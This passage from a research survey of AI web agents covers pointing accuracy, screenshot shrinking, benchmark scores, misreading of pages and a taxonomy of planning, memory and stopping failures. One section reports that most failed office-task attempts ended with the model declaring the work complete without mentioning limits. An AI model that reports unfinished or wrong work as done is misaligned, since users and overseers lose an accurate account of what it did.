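Coordinate clicking needs neither the list nor the labels, but it worked badly in early 2024. Zheng and colleagues also tested CogAgent, an open VLM that outputs coordinates, on the three Mind2Web test sets. It got 13.4% to 17.6% of steps right, compared with 32.4% to 40.2% for SeeAct with textual choices. The gap can't be attributed to pointing alone, because CogAgent also had to plan and its developers had not trained this version on Mind2Web.

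Researchers have since trained models specifically to point to elements on a screen. Each training example consists of a screenshot, a description of an element, and the coordinates to click. Web pages can supply these examples without hand labeling, because the browser computes the rectangle each element occupies.

In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) produced more than seven million such examples to train a family of small open web agents. They took screenshots from earlier agent runs and listed every clickable element in the accessibility tree. A template or GPT-5 then turned each element's name and role into a description. As the correct answer, they picked a random point inside the element's rectangle, usually near the centre, so that the model would learn that the whole button is clickable. MolmoWeb writes its answer as two percentages with two decimals, and the harness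 converts them into pixels.

A model also needs examples of whole tasks. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent from Microsoft that learned from about 145,000 recorded runs. The agents that produced the runs had the accessibility tree and a set-of-marks screenshot, and chose elements by number. Before training, the researchers replaced each number with the coordinates of the element's centre. Fara-7B itself gets only unmarked screenshots, basic information such as the web address, and its own earlier reasoning and actions.

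Fara-7B writes coordinates as ordinary text and is trained with the standard language-model loss, which doesn't account for how far a wrong coordinate is from the right one. The model has to learn from many examples that 541 is closer to 540 than 940 is. MolmoWeb's random points probably help with this, because they show a model many acceptable answers for the same kind of button.

This kind of training data depends on the accessibility tree, even though the finished agent does not. If an icon has no name in the tree, researchers have nothing to build a description from, so the model may see few examples of the same controls that a text-only agent can't identify. This might be one reason why Fara-7B points to text more accurately than to icons. On the web pages in ScreenSpot-v2, a standard pointing test, it hit 92.7% of the text targets and 82.2% of the icons and widgets.

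Reinforcement learning can improve pointing without any coordinates in the training data. Srivastava and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on successful runs by stronger models, then let it practise on 1,059 artificial tasks, rewarding it only when it finished a task. Its success rate on WARC-Bench rose from 48.3% after the first stage to 52.3% after the second. On their development tasks, it misplaced fewer clicks and got better at hitting small elements, such as calendar dates and nested menu items.

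### Small targets and shrunken screenshots

A small target leaves less room for error. Suppose the cable's "Add to cart" button is 120 pixels wide and 36 high, centred at (320, 540) in a 1,280 by 720 window, so it runs from 260 to 380 across the screen. The wish-list heart icon to its right is 24 pixels square and centred at (400, 540), so it runs from 388 to 412.

If the agent aims for the button and clicks 15 pixels too far right, at (335, 540), the click still lands well inside it. If it aims for the heart and clicks 15 pixels too far left, at (385, 540), it hits the gap and nothing happens. If it clicks 22 pixels too far left, at (378, 540), it hits the button and puts the cable in the cart.

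Shrinking the screenshot makes such errors larger. VLMs accept pictures only up to a certain size, and Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a pointing benchmark, give 1,344 by 1,344 pixels as the limit for UGround, a pointing model from 2024. Suppose the user has a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels:

1. The harness shrinks the screenshot to 1,344 by 756, which is 35% of its original width and height. The 24-pixel heart is now about 8 pixels wide and may be hard to recognise.
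2. The model points 5 pixels to the left of the heart's centre in the small picture.
3. The harness scales the answer back up by dividing by 0.35, so the click lands about 14 pixels off on the real screen. The heart extends only 12 pixels from its centre, and the click misses.

With the same 5-pixel error on a full-size screenshot, the click would have hit its target. Rounding the click's coordinates matters much less than shrinking the screenshot, because rounding to a grid from 0 to 1,000 moves the click by no more than 2 pixels, even on a screen this wide.

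Li and colleagues sorted the targets in ScreenSpot-v2 by size and found that the accuracy of all four models they checked fell as the targets got smaller. They built ScreenSpot-Pro to test models on small targets. It has 1,581 screenshots from three operating systems and 23 professional desktop programs, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. People with at least five years' experience with the programs captured their whole screens while they worked and marked the target for each instruction.

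The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro takes up 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot, which uses cropped screenshots. In a 1,280 by 720 window, a square target would be about 25 pixels wide at the first size and 136 at the second. When ScreenSpot-Pro was released in January 2025, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets.

Zooming in greatly improved OS-Atlas-7B's score, to 48.1%, without further training. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest which part of the screen probably contained the target, using general knowledge of how programs look. A "new" button, for example, is usually near "delete". The pointing model marked likely spots, and the harness cropped the most promising area and repeated the search inside it. Once the crop was small enough (1,280 pixels), the pointing model chose a target and GPT-4o checked it. Some of the gain may come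 from GPT-4o's knowledge of the programs, but the pointing model could evidently recognise many targets once they were large enough.

A small model can also learn to narrow the search itself. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) does this with a 7-billion-parameter model and reaches 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The model trained on 18,500 examples, while comparable models had used about ten million. The same method raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 26.8% to 38.7%.

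### Pointing scores in 2026

The largest models have since overtaken these systems without using zooming tools. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ScreenSpot-Pro scores for three models without tools.

| Model or system | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B (best at release, January 2025) | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B with guided zooming | 48.1% |
| *GUI-Spotlight* | 52.8% |
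| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |

OpenAI ran the Claude model as Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. GPT-6 Astra's score means it missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets. Some of these misses may come from choosing the wrong icon rather than from poor aim. An instruction such as "delete file or folder" requires knowing which icon does that, and a model that clicks the exact centre of the wrong icon gets no credit. Most web pages are much less crowded than AutoCAD, so the scores probably understate how well these models click on the web.

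Pointing scores depend heavily on the set-up. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking* reports that developers publish scores but seldom say which coordinate system, image size or prompt they used, or whether the model could zoom in. When Srivastava and colleagues gave several models the same prompt format and allowed only clicks, GPT-5 hit 26.4% of the targets in ScreenSpot-v2. In the same paper, GPT-5 completed 51.3% of WARC-Bench by clicking on screenshots, which it could hardly have done if it really missed three targets in four.

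A good pointing score does not guarantee a good web agent either:

| Model, with screenshots only | ScreenSpot-v2 | WARC-Bench | WebArena, without map tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.1% | 37.3% | 15.7% |
| The same model after Srivastava and colleagues' training | 82.4% | 52.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 51.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 85.1% | 64.8% | 38.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the best pointing score but the worst results on both kinds of task. Training lowered its pointing score by almost six points but raised its success on WebArena by eleven. In the pointing test, the model gets a description of the target and one try, whereas an agent has to work out what to click and can look at the result.

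Srivastava and colleagues also separated planning from execution, much as the oracle did for SeeAct. On the 165-task subset of WebArena, one model broke each task into short subtasks and another carried them out. With the original Qwen model in both roles, it completed 22.4% of the tasks. Using their trained model to carry out the subtasks raised this by 2.2 points, while using Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the planner raised it by 9.4. Carrying out a subtask involves more than clicking, so better clicks alone could have added little for this pair of models.

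### Agents that work from screenshots alone

MolmoWeb and Fara-7B must work out for themselves where on the screen to click. Gupta and colleagues list the two agents' scores next to those of agents that choose page elements by number. DeepShop, the second benchmark in the table, consists of shopping tasks.

| Agent | What it receives | WebVoyager | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Set-of-marks and tree | 65.1% | 16.0% |
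| o3 | Set-of-marks and tree | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | Set-of-marks and tree | 90.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Accessibility tree | 85.6% | 55.3% |
| Fara-7B | Screenshot | 73.5% | 26.2% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | Screenshot | 78.2% | 42.3% |
| Gemini's computer-use model | Screenshot | 88.6% | 62.0% |

Small agents that see only screenshots beat GPT-4o with marks, and Google's much larger screenshot agent came close to GPT-5 with marks on WebVoyager and beat it on DeepShop. So agents that have to point to where they click can now get strong results. But an automatic judge produced all of these scores. When people at the browser company Browserbase checked Fara-7B's runs on WebVoyager, they put its success rate at 62%, lower than the judge's score, and they also scored the other open models lower than the judge did.

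The Gemini 3 Flash agent produced most of the artificial runs that MolmoWeb learned from. It gets the page as text and identifies elements by number, while MolmoWeb has to find them in a picture. MolmoWeb-8B trails it by 7 points on WebVoyager and 13 on DeepShop. Gupta and colleagues name pointing as one possible cause, along with MolmoWeb's much smaller size and its need to read text from pixels, but they did not test these causes separately.

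Still, tree-based agents produced better training data than people did. Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 runs by people and 2,700 by agents that received the tree but no screenshots, all on the same instructions. They then trained a screenshot-only model on each set. The model trained on the agents' runs completed 53.0% of WebVoyager, and the one trained on people's runs completed 35.4%. People explore unfamiliar sites and take detours, which makes their runs longer and harder to imitate. The tree may also have let the agents go more directly to their targets.

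Awadallah and colleagues argue that agents that point at a screenshot fail more harmlessly than agents that pick from a list of elements. Because accessibility trees are often noisy and incomplete, an agent that picks from a list may choose an element that is hidden, has no effect or does not exist. It also generates a lot of text working out which numbered element to choose. A pointing agent may just click on an empty part of the page. The argument is reasonable for blank space but weaker for crowded pages, where a click that narrowly misses the wish-list button can buy the item instead. Awadallah and colleagues did not count how often either kind of error did damage.

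### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate matters when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% more than doubles the success rate on a long task. The SeeAct experiment is consistent with this, since the gap between oracle grounding and textual choices was wider on tasks that took more steps.

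Real agents do recover from some mistakes, however. Fara-7B hit 89.3% of targets in ScreenSpot-v2 and took 16.5 actions on an average WebVoyager task. If every action were a click with that accuracy and any miss ended the task, it would complete about 15% of such tasks. Human evaluators judged that it completed 62%, which would require about 97% accuracy per step. This calculation is rough because the number of actions varies enormously between tasks and many actions are not clicks. But it suggests that targets on ordinary websites are easier than those in the test, or that many of the agent's misses don't prevent it from completing the task, or both.

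If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its success rate over *n* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))*ⁿ*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. At 95% accuracy per step, repairing 35% of mistakes would raise the share of 20-step tasks it completes from 36% to 52%.

The 35% comes from an experiment by Yakovleva, Pärssinen and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Qwen2.5-VL to Improve Its Web Interaction Skills*. They saved 430 web pages, each with one element to click, and gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B the screenshots with a mouse cursor drawn on them. The model could only move the mouse or click. After each move, it could check in the next screenshot whether the cursor was on the target, and move again before clicking.

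When the agent's first cursor move missed, it corrected the mistake and went on to succeed only 1.9% of the time. Otherwise it mostly clicked anyway, assuming the move had worked. It also did worse when it could read its own earlier reasoning and actions. It succeeded 91–92% of the time with only the current screenshot, and 86–87% with this history. A real task with several steps could hardly be done without that history.

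Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model in two stages, each time with a copy of the same model as its teacher:

1. The teacher received hints with the correct action and the exact coordinates. The student got only the task and the screenshot and learned to give the same answers. It chose correctly between moving and clicking 94% of the time, up from 79%, and clicked more accurately, but it still never corrected a bad first move.
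2. The teacher, now the model from the first stage, worked without its history and with instructions to compare the cursor's position with the target's. The student had the history and no such instructions, and learned to act like the teacher anyway.

After the second stage, the model corrected 35% of its bad first moves. In the hardest setting, with the history visible and tasks phrased as a person might phrase them, its success rate rose from 86% to 94%. These results are for single clicks on saved pages, and the researchers left out targets covered by a banner or pop-up. The model's misses were also only mouse movements, so it could correct them before clicking. After a wrong click, a real agent may be on a different page and have to find its way back.

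A related problem is that MolmoWeb sometimes clicks the same spot repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues found that this happens more when the model always gives its most likely answer. If that answer is the wrong point and the screen doesn't change after the click, the most likely answer will usually be the same point again. Letting the model choose with some randomness among likely answers raised its success on WebVoyager from 61.4% to 68.5%.

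More steps give an agent more time to recover from mistakes. The Gemini 3 Flash tree agent completed 74.4% of WebVoyager tasks with a limit of 30 steps and 85.6% with a limit of 100. Starting again can help even more. When Gupta and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of four MolmoWeb-8B runs succeeded, the model's score rose from 78.2% to 94.7%. If every run had the same independent chance of success on every task, four runs would have solved 99.8%, so the model fails some tasks almost every time. To benefit from repeated runs, a user would need a reliable way to tell which one had worked.

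### Grounding errors that remain in 2026

Which mistakes an agent still makes depends mostly on the size of its model and on how it names its targets.

| Error | Models in which researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Misses small icons | Fara-7B (18% of web icons missed, against 7% of text targets); GPT-5.6 Sol (23% of ScreenSpot-Pro) and, much less often, GPT-6 Astra (7%) |
| Clicks the same wrong spot repeatedly | MolmoWeb, 4 and 8 billion parameters |
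| Clicks without checking where the cursor is | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for about two thirds of bad first moves even after training |
| Handles rare mouse actions badly | MolmoWeb, with dragging, hovering and scrolling inside a panel; Fara-7B has no drag action at all |
| Picks a hidden or non-existent element from a list | Agents that name elements by number, especially weak models with long text inputs |

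Models miss on rare actions because the artificial runs contain few examples of them. Tree-based agents seldom drag things or scroll inside a panel. People did these things in the recordings that Gupta and colleagues collected, but a model trained on both kinds of run almost always scrolled the whole page, even when it needed to scroll one element.

Ordinary clicks on web pages are no longer a major source of failure for the largest models, and in a 2026 test on office tasks the top models lost no points to clicking. Developers can now also avoid many of these clicks. OpenAI recommends in its developer documentation that GPT-6 Astra operate a browser by writing short scripts, with the mouse and keyboard tool as an alternative. A script can click a button by its name, repeat an action in a loop, and return a screenshot for the model to check. But the model still has to find unlabelled icons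 and drawings on a canvas by sight, because they have no name for a script to look up.

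## What do agents misread when they look at a page?

An agent can click where it meant to and still fail because it has misread the page. It may mistake a blue tablecloth for a red one, copy the wrong number from a spreadsheet, or accept a similar product as a match for a photo. The strongest models now make few such mistakes on ordinary documents. When they lose points there, misreading is usually the reason, according to *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a report by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Agents do far worse when they have to compare pictures from different pages.

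### Wrong colour, wrong row

One VisualWebArena task asked for the red tablecloth in the second row. Agents could find that row only in the marked screenshot, because the accompanying list of elements gave each element's text but not its position on the page. The GPT-4V agents from 2024 that chose a blue tablecloth apparently read "red" as a product option, like a size, rather than as a way to tell the tablecloths apart.

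Koh and colleagues rated this task easy, both visually and in the number of actions it needs. GPT-4V with marks completed only 30.1% of the tasks rated easy on both counts, so failures on simple pages were common at the time.

Newer models still get visible attributes wrong, though on harder judgments. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 204 research questions about the open web that depend on pictures. In one, the agent has to identify a backpack from a photo, then go through the maker's other laptop backpacks. It should keep those with an arched main zipper, an open side pocket and a flat front compartment that covers at least half the front, and drop those with wide flaps or a lot of webbing. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, identified the bag correctly, but kept one bag it should have dropped and rejected another because it saw a flap or webbing. It then looked up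 weights and prices and used them to rank the wrong set of bags.

Some of these criteria are matters of degree, such as whether a compartment covers half the front, so a person might also hesitate over a few bags. People are less likely to disagree about position. In two other failed runs from the same benchmark, one agent skipped a stop on a route shown in the picture and another picked the wrong landform as the next in a sequence, so both went on to search for the wrong thing.

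### Giving up the right item

Two of the VisualWebArena agents found the right product and then rejected it. The agent that read only captions added a poster with waves to the wish list, then removed it. The other agent, which had marked screenshots, had to buy the item with a banana theme from a page of products. It put the right item in the cart and went to the checkout, but stopped there, writing that the item did not seem to fit the description.

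The prompt that Koh and colleagues used helps to explain this. At each step, the agent received the instruction, the current page, the open tabs, the web address and its last action, but not earlier screenshots or its own earlier reasoning. By the time it reached the checkout, it could no longer see the page on which it had recognised the item, and a checkout page usually shows a product's name and at most a small picture. The agent therefore judged the item a second time, probably on weaker evidence.

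Koh and colleagues list both cases as failures over long tasks, and both involve memory at least as much as sight. A one-line note carried over from the product page would probably have prevented the mistake in the banana order. It would not have helped with the poster, because that agent had never had evidence of any waves. Many newer agents, such as Fara-7B, keep their earlier reasoning in the input.

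### Reading numbers and lines in office documents

Office files are a good test of reading because software can check every value afterwards. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published results on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. Each task gives the agent a short brief and one or more files to edit. The agent works only from screenshots, without the document's text, an accessibility tree or direct access to the file. The tree would not help much with a spreadsheet, because Office draws much of its interface on a canvas.

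The agents had 15 browser tools for actions like clicking at a point, typing and scrolling, and could send several actions in one call. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, with 50 more if the agent had to deliver a second file, and the time limit was two hours. A program that used no AI model then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. A score of 98% therefore means that the agent earned 98% of the available credit on average, not that it fully completed 98% of the tasks, so the scores are not comparable with the success rates on WebArena or VisualWebArena.

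| Model | All 52 tasks | 50 tasks without line-following | Share of lost points from the two line-following tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | All |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | Over 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | Over 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | Over 80% |

Artificial Analysis ran all four models at their highest reasoning setting and estimated how long each model takes per task from its output length and usual speed. Sol and Astra take about 1.5 minutes, Terra 1.9 and Opus 7.8, while the weaker MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes about an hour.

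Most of the leading models' losses come from two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. Opus lost 2 per cent of the points across all 52 tasks, or about one task's worth. It lost them all on these two tasks, so it must have lost roughly half the points there. The ranking of the top four also depends on these two tasks, because the other 50 barely separate the models.

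Artificial Analysis then examined why seven models had lost points. Reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the losses, depending on the model. Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. These percentages are shares of very different totals, however. Opus, for example, lost only 2 points out of 100 overall.

Artificial Analysis illustrates the format with a small spreadsheet, which also shows how a reading error can end up in a file. The June column lists 130, 52 and 18, and the agent has to fill in the total. It clicks the empty cell, types 200 and presses Enter. If it had misread the 18 as 13, it would have typed 195, and Excel would have saved the wrong total without an error message. An agent that typed the formula `=SUM(C2:C4)` would avoid this error, because Excel would take the values directly from the cells.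 So the effect of a misreading depends partly on whether the agent copies values by eye or lets the program fetch them.

Following a line in a screenshot is much harder for a model than reading typed digits in a clean font. The model has to keep track of the line past everything it crosses or runs beside, and a single mistake leads to the wrong end point. Models have also learned what digits should look like, which makes them easier to read.

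Artificial Analysis tried to make the benchmark harder by revising tasks until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and enlarging the parts of tasks where agents had gone wrong. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. That is good evidence that the strongest models can read ordinary office documents on screen, but little evidence of how well they read photographs, where they may need to identify a shade of red or the shape of a buckle.

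### The same tasks without a screen

To measure how using a browser affects the models' scores, Artificial Analysis gave them the same briefs and files without one. The models had three tools, for running code, viewing an image and finishing the task. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, at or close to full marks.

The result for Opus is the most informative because it already had a perfect score on 50 of the tasks in the browser, so any gain must have come from the two line-following tasks. A PowerPoint or Excel file normally stores a drawn line as an object with coordinates, so a program can probably look up where the line starts and ends. The models could also have produced an enlarged picture and viewed that. Either way, Opus solved much more of the two tasks once it no longer depended on screenshots of the page.

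This comparison doesn't perfectly isolate reading, because running code also changes how an agent acts on the file. A few briefs still named steps in the Office interface, such as Cut (Ctrl+X), which may have put the code runs at a slight disadvantage. But Opus, Terra and Sol had lost nothing to clicking, typing or saving, so reading most likely accounts for most of the gap.

The difference in cost is much larger than the difference in score:

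| Model | Browser | Code tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, per attempt | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, per attempt | $2.90 | $0.94 |

Astra and Sol also cost about half as much with code as with the browser. The browser's extra cost covers everything an agent does there, including scrolling and clicking, not just looking at screenshots.

The saving was larger on a second set of 25 banking tasks, which have a median of ten source files and allow 350 to 900 turns. On these tasks, using code cost about 80% less than using the browser for Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. A program can search ten files at once, while an agent that sees a document one screen at a time has to scroll through all of it. If the user can provide the file, there seems to be little reason to make an agent read it off a screen.

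### Why reading errors go unreported

Artificial Analysis told the models to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported that the work was done without mentioning any limit. Some of these attempts lost points for reasons other than misreading, and such reasons account for up to about half of the losses in one of the seven audited models. Reading errors were still the most common cause overall, and they are especially hard for an agent to notice.

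A failed click often produces a visible sign, such as an error message or an unchanged page, but a misread number does not. In the June example, the click works, the file saves, and the next screenshot shows 195 in the cell, as the agent intended. The agent can find the error on screen only by reading the column again, and the same model may well misread it the same way.

The repeated runs suggest that this happens often. For Terra, Luna, Haiku and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. If a model got each item wrong at random 2% of the time and tried everything twice, only about 2% of its lost points would be on items it missed both times. The actual shares are far higher, so some items must be consistently difficult for a given model.

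This limits what a user gains by running an agent several times and taking the majority answer. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but when an error recurs every time, all the runs agree on the wrong value, which makes it look more reliable than it is. A check that reads the data another way would probably do better, such as a formula, a script that opens the file, or a model from another developer. Artificial Analysis did not test any of these as a check on the browser runs, although the code results show that there is often a second way to get the data.

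### Carrying a picture from page to page

When a task's instruction includes a picture, the agent may also have to compare it with pictures it finds many pages later. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4V did slightly better on such tasks than on the rest, but most of these tasks take place on a single shop or forum. In later benchmarks, agents work across the open web.

The earliest of these benchmarks had a loophole. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) reports that in MMSearch, a 2024 benchmark, an agent could run a reverse image search on the question's picture, get a name, and do everything else with text. Such a task requires recognising only one thing, once. MM-BrowseComp (2025) was designed to prevent this, with 224 questions that text alone cannot answer. *VSearcher* (2026), a paper on training search agents, counts 122 that include a picture in the question itself. In the others, the agent sees pictures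 only while browsing.

MM-BrowseComp also has a strict score, which counts a correct answer only if the agent found the evidence for it. This excludes lucky guesses, but an agent can score low without misreading anything, because much of the evidence is in videos or special files that, according to *VisBrowse-Bench*, the agents' tools often cannot open.

*BrowseComp-V³* (2026) has 300 questions whose evidence is all publicly searchable. People with PhD-level expertise had up to 30 minutes per question and answered 68.0% correctly, while GPT-5.2 answered 36.0% correctly. The gap was smaller on intermediate steps, where people completed 82.9% and GPT-5.2 completed 57.7%. So the model often completed some of the steps but didn't reach the correct answer.

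Across four models, the most common errors were failures to find or make out the relevant detail in an image. The proprietary models made far fewer of these errors than the open ones, and their main limit was becoming planning over many steps. Comparing images was only a little harder than reading one. GPT-5.2 completed 61.8% of the steps when the relevant details lay in one region of an image, 55.3% when it had to combine several regions, and 57.9% when it had to reason across images.

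Wu and colleagues' benchmark, from November 2026, demands more comparing than the earlier ones. Its agents do not operate pages with a mouse. They call tools that search the web, read a page's text, search for images, find the source of an image, and crop and enlarge part of one. The table gives the share of questions answered completely and correctly:

| What the question requires | Questions | GPT-5.5, no tools | GPT-5.5 with search | Kimi K3 with search |
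|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the picture of every item in a set | 68 | 1.5% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Following a chain of clues | 34 | 2.9% | 23.5% | 32.4% |
| A chain of clues and a set | 34 | 8.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Telling look-alikes apart | 34 | 0.0% | 38.2% | 41.2% |
| Using order or position in a picture | 34 | 23.5% | 50.0% | 47.1% |
| All | 204 | 6.4% | 25.5% | 26.5% |

Kimi K3 scored highest, at 26.5%. Wu and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 models that did well on the office tasks, so the best agents of December 2026 might score higher.

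### Near matches and missed details

Wu and colleagues also include 17 runs, ten of them failures. They chose these as typical cases, so the selection does not show how common each mistake is. In several of the failures, the agent described the picture in words early on and then relied on that description.

One question shows part of an old topographic map and asks which map it comes from, what its canyon is called today, and which national monument the canyon belongs to. GPT-5.5 searched for the canyon's old name and the word "Gravel". It found a 1969 map of Mondovi, in Washington state, whose description mentions a canyon of the same name and a gravel pit. The agent treated this as an exact match, although it never obtained a picture of the Mondovi map to compare with the one in the question. A list it opened later also included a canyon in Arizona, but it kept searching in Washington.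 It ended with the wrong canyon and found no monument.

For another question, the agent had to identify a motorcycle from a photo and then check the maker's other models in the same category for gold or red fork tubes. The reverse image search failed, and GPT-5.5 settled on a Honda Rebel, a cruiser, without establishing what the photo showed. It then examined only cruisers and reported that none had the right fork tubes. That result should have made it doubt the category, but it never went back to the photo.

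Fine details matter most when two products look nearly alike. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to name a camera accessory. Its searches found the correct model, but it preferred the written descriptions of a similar one. In another run, an agent had to identify a photosynthometer, an instrument for measuring photosynthesis. It also found the right candidate but kept its first interpretation of the parts.

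Qwen3.5-397B answered one such question correctly by comparing the photo with other pictures. The photo showed a laboratory instrument with a silver frame and dark perforated plates, which the agent first took for a plate holder from a FastPrep-96 machine. It then searched for pictures of that product, saw that the holder was blue, and dropped the guess. A reverse image search led it to a German product page for a grain cutter, a tool for cutting barley grains to test their quality, and a caption in a research paper confirmed the name. The agent's first guess was no better than those in the failed runs, but it looked for a picture that could prove the guess wrong.

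None of the 16 models that Wu and colleagues tested without tools correctly answered any look-alike question. With search, the best systems reached 44.1%. Most people couldn't identify a grain cutter by sight either, so the agent gets most of the information it needs from search results and then has to choose between candidates that differ only in small details.

### Checking many pictures

The lowest scores were on questions about whole sets. In one success, GLM-5.3-Flash cropped 12 museum objects out of a single picture, looked up each one and assigned the right photography equipment to all 12. Small errors add up over a set as they do over the steps of a long task, so an agent with 95% accuracy per object would get all 12 right only about half the time. Consistent with this, GPT-5.5 averaged 44.1% on the set questions with partial credit but got only 8.8% of them completely right.

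The test conditions probably lowered these scores further. Wu and colleagues allowed each agent 20 images per question, including crops. One question requires a judgment on each of 30 architectural drawings whose titles do not reveal what they show, so an agent could not have looked at them all one by one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also received raw data instead of pictures when it opened the image files. It classified two drawings and said it could not verify the other 28. It could report this gap because it had a list of the drawings it had not seen. The office agents had no such reason to mention a limit, because they had seen every number they got wrong.

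Wu and colleagues tested how much seeing the retrieved images helps by running three models under three conditions. In every condition, the agent saw the pictures in the question. The "text" agents could search only for text. The "descriptions" agents could also search for images, but received a general description of each one, written by a separate call to the same model. The "images" agents saw the retrieved images and could crop them.

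| Model | Text | Descriptions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.3% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.3% | 19.1% | 22.5% |

Image search clearly helped the two stronger models. When DeepSeek went from images to text, it lost 26 correct answers and gained five, which is far too lopsided to be chance. The effect of replacing images with descriptions is less certain. DeepSeek lost 20 correct answers and gained 13, a net loss of seven that could easily be luck. Descriptions lose detail, but Wu and colleagues suggest that they may also spare the agent some of the work of keeping track of many images. The 13 questions that DeepSeek got right with descriptions but not with images are consistent with that, although each condition was run only once, so some of those answers might have been different on a second try.

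## Which failures have little to do with seeing?

An agent can read a page correctly, click where it meant to, and still fail because it plans poorly, forgets what it read two pages earlier, doesn't check whether a form went through, or stops at the wrong time. Mistakes like these outnumbered visual ones when the WebVoyager researchers sorted their agent's errors in 2024, and again in a 2026 audit of failed runs from five benchmarks.

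### What stopped the WebVoyager agent

He et al. sampled 300 of their 643 tasks and labeled each failed run with its main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck in navigation | 44.4% | The agent ran out of steps |
| Visual grounding | 24.8% | It misread unusual characters, missed a small change on the page, or chose a neighbouring element |
| Hallucination | 21.8% | It gave an answer that looked right but wasn't, or took a valid but wrong action |
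| Prompt misalignment | 9.0% | Its reply contained no usable action, or it stopped while admitting that the task was unfinished |

The percentages fit a total of 133 failed runs, of which 59 got stuck and 33 had a visual grounding error.

The agent completed 59.1% of all the tasks. If the failure labels are accurate, eliminating its visual grounding errors would have raised that to about 69%, but only if none of the repaired runs had then failed for another reason. If it had never got stuck, its success rate could have risen by up to 18 points.

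But the labels do not separate causes cleanly. "Stuck in navigation" describes how a run ended, and He and colleagues list three ways of getting there. Sometimes the agent typed a vague search and kept browsing irrelevant results instead of rewording the search, which is poor planning. Sometimes it could not find a small scrollable panel and kept scrolling to no effect, which begins with a failure to see. And sometimes it stopped halfway down a page, unsure whether to scroll up or down. That looks more like a memory lapse, because an agent that remembered starting at the top would know to continue down. The harness kept all of the agent's earlier thoughts and actions but only the three latest observations, which He and colleagues think made it repeat mistakes.

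"Hallucination" also covers different kinds of failure. In one example, the agent was asked for the cheapest product and named a cheap one that happened to be on the screen, without sorting the list. In another, it typed into the wrong text box, which is a grounding error by most definitions.

A single run can also fit two labels. Suppose an agent clicks a date, fails to notice that the calendar has changed, and clicks again until its 15 steps are gone. The agent misread the page and got stuck as a result, but the table records only one cause for each failure. Visual errors therefore probably played some part in more than 24.8% of the failures.

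### Five kinds of failure

It helps to define the kinds by what the agent got wrong, not by how the run ended:

- A perception failure is a misreading of the page. The WebVoyager agent sometimes took a date on a calendar for one of the numbers that the harness had drawn on the elements.
- A planning failure is a choice of steps that would not complete the task even if each step worked, such as looking for the cheapest product without sorting or comparing prices.
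- A memory failure is the loss of something the agent had already seen or been told.
- A checking failure is not finding out whether an action had its intended effect. In WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues found agents that had filled in a record without saving it, which a look at the list of records would have revealed.
- A stopping failure is ending the run too early, or carrying on after the work is done or has stopped making progress.

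Koh and colleagues describe several VisualWebArena runs that failed even though the agent could see well enough. One task was to order a six-pack of green chocolate bars and then leave a review, with three stars if shipping came to more than 7% of the price and five stars otherwise. GPT-4V with set-of-marks planned all of this correctly and found the right product, but the "Add to cart" button was just below the visible part of the page, and the agent gave up instead of scrolling. Better vision would not have prevented this stopping failure, because the button was not in the screenshot.

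In another task, GPT-4V had to compare two makeup palettes open in separate tabs and spent most of its steps switching between them. The agent kept no record of earlier pages, so each switch removed the other palette from its input. Koh and colleagues expect better tracking of past states to reduce such loops.

A third task was to add South Korea's country code to the phone number in the user's account. The agent typed the new number without deleting the old one. It evidently saw that the result was wrong, because it tried to correct it, but it could not work out the cause. Each attempt added another copy of the number until the agent ran out of steps.

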